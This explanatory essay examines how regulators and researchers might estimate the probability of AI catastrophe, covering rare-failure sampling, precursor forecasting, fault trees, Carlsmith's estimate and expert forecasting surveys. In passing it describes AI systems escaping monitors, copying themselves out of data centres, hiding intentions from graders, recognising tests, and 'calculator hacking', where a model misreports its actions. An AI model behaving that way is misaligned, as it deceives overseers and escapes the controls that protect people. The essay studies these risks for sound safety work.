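Angell and colleagues measure such rates with fewer samples by pushing the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sampling from this unsafe version, and correcting the estimate for the push. They can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

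Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that safety training had made rare. In one example, they trained a model to compare passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failure before or after the training, so direct testing on that scale could not show whether the training had helped. Their method reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities and keeps going until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000.

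These are good results, but someone has to specify the failure in advance, and the methods that amplify a failure also have to produce it many times. That is acceptable when the failure is a badly written password check, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

### When rare failures have a different cause

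Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, the forecast of the worst case was too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how extrapolation can fail when a rare kind of input is missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, a model has to keep a password secret. Most messages are moderately clever attempts to extract it, but 0.32% contain text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 messages usually has none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually has at least one. A line fitted to the highest scores in such a test set therefore describes only the ordinary attempts. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical overall and still have worst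 cases that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But the training has to include examples of the rare kind of input, so it offers no protection against kinds nobody has thought of.

Extrapolation is reliable only if rare failures share a mechanism with common ones and the system stays the same. Suppose a curve fitted to ordinary failures gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but an unrelated kind of failure has a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The total risk is then about a hundred times the estimate, yet the data on ordinary failures would look the same if the second kind did not exist. Fitting the curve does not reduce the number of trials testers would need to rule out the second kind by observation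 alone.

A superintelligence would probably break both conditions. A system can take permanent control of a country's infrastructure only if it outwits the people defending it. Weaker systems that try will be caught, so their record will contain small incidents and no takeovers, however long it gets. A curve fitted to those incidents describes attempts that the defenders stopped. Greater capability could open a route to catastrophe that earlier systems didn't have, much as the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 drew energy from a reaction its designers had left out of their calculations.

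In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They distinguish between events that have happened, events that people have only imagined, and events that nobody has imagined. A curve fitted to past losses has data only from the first group.

### Measuring precursors across successive models

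The developer might reply that catastrophes have precursors. Before a model seized control, its predecessors might have deceived users or evaded monitors more and more often. Researchers could measure these behaviours in each new model and extrapolate the trend.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made forecasts of this kind at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and later in real use of the new model. Over 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

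Some failure rates carry over from one model to the next, but neighbouring models in a series are very similar. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The worst miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a trend based on earlier models would have missed it. An audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release, but only because the new model existed and could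 be run.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They also say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large jump in what models can do.

To extend such a trend to a superintelligence, researchers would need a precursor they could measure the same way in every generation of models. Keeping the measurement consistent may get harder, because graders often detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The models would also have to mistake the tests for real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate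 for their simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Researchers would also need a record of forecasts made before release and checked afterwards, including some that span large jumps in capability. Developers would have to avoid training models specifically to stop showing the precursor, because that could remove the warning sign without removing its cause.

Even a perfect forecast of how often a precursor occurs would leave out how often it leads to catastrophe. Suppose the precursor is an attempt at something dangerous. One generation of models makes an attempt in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A much later generation makes an attempt in only 1 of 100,000 tasks, but one in ten causes a catastrophe. Attempts have become a hundred times rarer, while the risk per task has risen from one in a trillion to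 one in a million. Developers can measure the trend in attempts on weaker models. To estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, they would have to work out what a more capable system must do to succeed and what could still stop it.

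## Building the figure from a chain of steps

A developer could instead use probabilistic risk assessment, as nuclear engineers do. They would list what a superintelligence would have to do to cause a catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail, estimate the probability of each step, and combine these probabilities into one figure. This method doesn't require running a system until it causes a disaster or extrapolating far beyond the data.

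### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers draw the steps in two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event" and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from something going wrong and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could hold or fail. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large project to use both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

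Suppose the top event is that a model copies itself out of its developer's data centre without anyone noticing. The tree has three basic events:

- The model attempts it this year (10%).
- The monitor is switched off at the time (2%).
- The monitor is running but misses the attempt (1%).

Either problem is enough to make the monitor fail, so an OR gate joins them. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%. Adding the two probabilities gives 3%, which is nearly the same because unlikely problems rarely occur together. Addition fails for large probabilities, since two 60% chances would add up to 120%. An escape requires both an attempt and a monitor failure, so an AND gate joins them and their probabilities multiply, giving 10% × 2.98%, or about 0.3% (1 in 340).

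The event tree gives the same answer. It starts with the attempt and follows two branches to an escape. The branch where the monitor is off has a probability of 0.2%, and the branch where a working monitor misses the attempt has a probability of just under 0.1%. About two-thirds of the risk comes from the monitor being off, so halving the monitor's downtime would reduce the risk more than halving its error rate. Engineers often value a tree more for this kind of comparison than for the total.

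### When one cause defeats two safeguards

Multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the events are independent or each probability already takes the others into account. Suppose two safeguards, tested separately, each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats both 0.1% of the time, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000, ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

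Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would help very little. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million times, but if the stolen password also opens the third, the rate stays at about 1 in 1,000. However many safeguards a developer adds, it can't claim one in a million without showing that the combined probability of all common causes is lower than that.

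An analyst can add a known common cause to the tree as a separate event, but can't add causes that nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might find some. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a machine follows fixed physical laws, while an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers never knew about. They compare assessing the risks of such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

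Nobody can yet divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, so analysts can't calculate its reliability as they would a power grid's, from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Analysts of AI risk therefore tend to make each step an event in the world, such as "companies deploy unsafe systems", and to judge its probability instead of measuring it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

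The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

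| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
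| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate was therefore about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, which could happen without extinction. The 5.4% in the row above is an estimate for something closer to a permanent loss of control.

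Carlsmith explains why he is uncertain about each number. He thinks safe systems could be hard to build because developers select AI systems by their measured behaviour and do not directly control their objectives. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems. If AI systems caused $1 trillion of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, people might well contain the problem before they lost all power, though he thinks the outlook would already be dire.

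In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the individual premises. In an earlier exchange about the report, he had said he was considering a higher probability that $1 trillion of damage would grow into full disempowerment, because a world that suffers the first may be much more likely to suffer the second. If the whole increase came from that premise, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the total to reach even 10%.

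Neither total is the figure the regulator needs, because both include the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. A developer that applies for permission removes that doubt and shows that it has an incentive to build. Without the first two premises, Carlsmith's original numbers give about 9.9%, nearly 100,000 times the developer's one in a million. His premises also describe a world with many developers, some of them reckless, and systems that may fall well short of a superintelligence. A regulator would need new probabilities that reflect the proposed system and the rules it would operate under.

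### How far the product can move

Small changes to the probability of each step make a large difference to the product. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, while six at 80% give 26%, more than five times as much. Yet it would be hard to prove that 60% was right and 80% wrong for any one of Carlsmith's premises.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He calls the numbers unstable and warns readers not to rely heavily on them.

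The number of steps also matters. If twenty steps each have a 50% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives about one in a million. A developer could reach that figure by listing twenty things that "would have to happen" and professing complete uncertainty about each, without claiming that any of them is unlikely.

### The dispute over splitting a claim into steps

Critics of this kind of estimate call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

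According to Arbital, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. He more likely erred in the later stages, whose probabilities should have assumed that Trump had already won the earlier ones. People find it hard to imagine how much such a surprise would change their minds. They also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each extra stage lowers the product, which tempts sceptics to add more stages.

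The same thing can happen with AI, with carelessness as the common cause instead of a stolen password. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 30% chance in a careful one. An analyst who doesn't know which world is real would give every step 60%, and might multiply them to get 4.7%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is about 27%. By the time five of the steps have happened, the world is almost certainly the careless one, and the chance of the last step is about 90%.

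In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2^*n*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspected it came mostly from the multi-step format.

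Carlsmith anticipated part of this by including a version with only three premises in his report: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps had no effect.

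Soares's own estimates are a better measure of how much splitting the argument matters. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument lowered his answer by eight percentage points, but the two men differ by more than 70 points on the three-premise version. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI and how people would respond to it.

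They disagree in particular about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale may never come. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replies that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke bans and intense international cooperation. He points to the public reaction to the far smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

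On the method itself, Carlsmith replies that some claims do depend on many conditions. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and treating this as one step would only hide how unlikely it is. He thinks an analyst has to divide an argument where its claims naturally separate and make any shared cause its own premise. Three premises seem to him close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, safety has to be hard, and people have to fail to achieve it.

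Soares wants people to write a chain for survival as well as for catastrophe. In his illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take safety seriously and work on it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without one of the three, for instance if a research community that was only moderately competent solved an easy problem. In either kind of chain, the result depends heavily on whether all the conditions are necessary.

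A practical test of a developer's application is to build a second chain of steps, one that leads to safety. If the chain leading to catastrophe gives a probability of one in a million, the chain leading to safety should give 99.9999%. A developer that could not defend the second figure would have little reason to believe the first.

### Routes the chain leaves out

A single chain gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, and the total has to include the others. Carlsmith accepts that the figure he gets by multiplying his steps is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He entirely excludes people who use AI to seize power and AI failures that do not involve power-seeking.

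Soares thought the routes to catastrophe left out of the chain deserved more weight, while Carlsmith doubted that they made up close to half of the total risk. If they did make up half, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5% to 10%. Omissions matter far more when the estimate is tiny, because the omitted routes can then account for most of the risk. A curve fitted to ordinary failures can miss most of the risk for the same reason.

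Listing more routes can also bias the estimate. An analyst who joins many routes with OR gates and gives each a moderate probability can push the total toward 100%, just as a long chain can push it toward 0. Soares points out that with six routes at even odds, the chance of at least one is 63/64. The structure of the tree can therefore determine the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence, so a regulator should ask who chose that structure.

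### Estimating what AI adds to an existing risk

Since 2025, several groups have tried to turn such estimates into a repeatable procedure. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, begins with harms that people already cause without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a type of risk, by combining kinds of attacker, target and method.
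2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate all of these for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each estimate.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total harm.

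Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The baseline is 20 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If experts think a new model would raise the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 4%, the estimated damage rises to $60 million a year, $40 million of it due to AI.

Experts give a range for each quantity as well as a best guess. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result might be "a 10% chance of more than $500 million of damage a year". This shows the uncertainty much better than a single product of the best guesses does, but the simulation must account for which quantities move together. If it draws them independently when they share a cause, it will usually make extreme outcomes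 look too rare.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. Loss of control would be much harder to estimate. Cybercrime existed before AI, so experts can start from real attacks, but there is no baseline rate for losing control of a superintelligence, so they would have to supply the whole probability instead of adjusting a known one.

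Murray and colleagues also note that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, require extremely high confidence in every claim to justify high confidence in the conclusion. If an argument rests on 50 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only about 61%. Keeping the chance of any false claim below one in a million would require each claim to have less than about a 1 in 50 million chance of being false.

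### Starting from the system

Wisakanto and colleagues include loss of control from the start. They worry that assessors study only the dangers people already talk about, so their method has assessors work through a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace how harm could spread from each feature, and work backwards from each kind of harm to the features that would make it possible. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook turns the results into a risk report card. Murray and colleagues consider this systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

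The method places probabilities in wide bands, each spanning one or more orders of magnitude, because nobody has the data for precise values. The suggested calculation multiplies three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. For loss of control, the second factor would presumably have to cover what the system does on its own.

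Wide bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise number does, but the uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies them. If each of three factors is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the product is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The developer could quote the bottom of that range and the regulator could fear the top, while agreeing on every band. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves say that the most dependable assurances would come from proof, and that no current method can guarantee safety.

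### Pricing disasters that exist only on paper

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI catastrophes in their paper on "dark speculation". One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including how each unfolds and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

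The two teams work independently, so the people who invent a frightening story do not also decide how probable it is. In the underlying model, which is common in insurance, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total is the sum of the losses. If an event happens once in 200 years on average and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that repeating the cycle helps people imagine events they had not thought of before, which they can then at least try to estimate.

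The proposal covers both misuse and AI systems that act outside human oversight. It should work well for finding branches missing from a fault tree, but underwriters may not be able to supply the probabilities. In the Atlanta exercise, they were told that the bomb had gone off and only had to estimate the damage to buildings and businesses they already insured. For a superintelligence, the regulator mainly needs to know how likely the event is.

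Each detail added to a story also makes that exact story less likely. A thousand separate stories, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together add up to a risk of one in a million. Underwriters could therefore be right to call each story negligible while the total risk is still too high.

### Models that include the dependencies

One alternative to a simple tree is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Carelessness could then appear once, with arrows to all the steps it affects, which would remove the assumption that those steps are independent. However, people have to supply many more numbers, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

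Jackson and colleagues compared this approach with SaferAI's, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They found no consensus on the best method for modelling AI risk, even though developers following the EU AI Act's code of practice are supposed to use the "state of the art". Their review focuses on misuse, specifically cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only some kinds of loss of control. They add that cybersecurity risk models were designed for human attackers, not for an AI system that acts on its own.

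The most developed numerical work is on misuse, where estimates can start from past attacks. For loss of control, analysts have outlined procedures and a few people have published numbers, but those numbers still rest on personal judgement.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, demanded that companies building superintelligence calculate the probability of losing control of it, rather than just feel good about their chances. He calls this the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who is said to have accepted the first nuclear test only after a calculation put the risk of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000.

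A related MIT paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), estimates that when an AI system has a certain large lead in general ability over its overseer, oversight succeeds between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the type of oversight. These estimates assume that simplified experiments are a good guide to real oversight. The overseer gets a single step in the experiments, whereas real oversight would involve many, and the paper cautions that the results do not immediately carry over. Researchers also instructed the models to deceive, which may differ from deception that a system develops by itself.

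The paper defines the Compton constant for a single attempt at "nested" oversight, in which each AI system helps control a more capable one. It treats the frequency of such attempts as a separate quantity that good policy might reduce. Even with a low Compton constant, the total risk could therefore be high if there are many attempts.

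## Asking experts

Any diagram an analyst draws needs probabilities. For a superintelligence, most of these would come from personal judgement, and a regulator would not want to rely on the developer's own staff for them. Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from a panel of experts.

In a careful elicitation, the organisers first choose a panel, which should include people who disagree. They then word each question precisely enough that everyone could later agree whether the event had happened. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's, because people in a meeting tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. The experts then discuss their reasons, and each makes a second private estimate. Finally, the organisers combine the estimates into one.

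The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi, the best-known method for questioning a group of experts, in the 1950s. The experts never meet. A coordinator collects their answers, sends everyone an anonymous summary with the reasons, and asks again, usually for several rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360.

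Convergence of this kind does not show that the final answers are accurate. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something, or because they are tired of defending an unusual number. A regulator who sees only the last round cannot tell which happened, so the organisers should publish the first round too.

### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" to give more weight to experts who can show that they judge uncertainty well. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers ten or twenty "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

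These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p*ᵢ is the expected share in band *i* and *s*ᵢ the actual share over *N* questions, the model calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

A large value means the expert's ranges fit the truth badly. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a value at least this large by chance. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability approximately.

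With 20 seed questions, an expert's 90% ranges should miss the truth about twice. An expert whose ranges miss six times, half of them too high and half too low, scores about 0.10. One whose ranges miss ten times scores about 0.00014. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 750 times the weight of the second, though in practice the second would probably fall below a cut-off and get no weight.

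Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and checked the results on the rest. On a measure that combines accuracy with precision, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted panel in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result that favourable would occur about once in 1,500 tries.

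The weighted panels' advantage came from precision. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels, but their ranges were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions. That trade may suit someone planning a budget, but a regulator worried about a rare disaster might prefer wider ranges that contain the truth more often.

Suitable seed questions are also hard to find for superintelligence. A panel on volcanoes can answer questions about past eruptions, but no superintelligence has been built to ask about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Organisers could ask about next year's benchmark scores, but good answers would show that an expert understands the pace of AI progress, not that they know whether people could control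 a superintelligence.

Like twenty clean tests, twenty seed questions are too few to test very small probabilities. An expert who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance would score almost the same as one who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts about threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

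Participants first made forecasts alone. They next worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast. They hoped that people who understood their opponents would be more reliable about the distant future, but nobody can test that yet.

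These were the median estimates for 2100, with "catastrophe" meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Even the superforecasters' figure for AI is 3,800 times the developer's estimate of one in a million. But their figure, like Carlsmith's total, accounts for the chance that nobody builds such a system.

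*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions. Weighting the groups' forecasts by their accuracy on those questions would therefore not have settled the dispute.

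The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex topics. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many people who might have persuaded others or been persuaded themselves had left.

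The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. Because these subjects require very different knowledge, the pattern suggests that an expert's answer about AI partly reflects a general view of how fragile the world is.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from all causes. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the probability at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper takes this as a sign that people who best understand the opposing arguments see less risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, so participants with extreme views would tend to predict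 others' forecasts badly whether or not their own views were correct.

### Eight weeks of argument

If lack of engagement was the problem, a smaller and more intensive discussion might bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" domain experts discussed the question in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

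The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small, and not all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

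The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so these figures do not represent experts in general. They found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. The figures also cover only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI that took permanent control but kept a large and prosperous human population would not count.

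Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

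They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best crux for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

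An individual could still learn a lot from a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues give a fairly informative example, in which a concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. (The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to be 25%, or the participant should already have changed the estimate.) But an answer that changed one group's estimate could leave the other's unchanged, because the questions that would move the concerned group most were about research on controlling AI, while those that would move the sceptics most were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

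Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A regulator who asked only about the risk by 2100 would therefore miss most of the risk the sceptics foresaw.

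The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future.

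The regulator therefore has to choose between two views of the world that 80 hours of work did not reconcile. The choice might matter less for policy than one would expect from the numbers, since several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 with more than 300 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios.

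| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is closer to the developer's application, and its 10% is 100,000 times the figure the developer claims. But the experts, like Carlsmith, were not assessing one proposed system and its safeguards. A world of rapid progress might also differ from a slow one in other ways that affect the risk, so the five-fold difference by 2100 does not isolate the effect of faster AI.

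In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so the superforecasters were not dismissing harm from AI in general. Forecasters disagreed about whether such events would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, much as Carlsmith and Soares did about warnings.

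### How the question changes the answer

All of these surveys asked for percentages. As part of the 2022 tournament project, FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample instead gave their answers as "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

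The developer's estimate of one in a million lies between the two answers. A developer that surveyed the public could report that people put the risk far above or far below its own estimate, depending on which form of the question it used.

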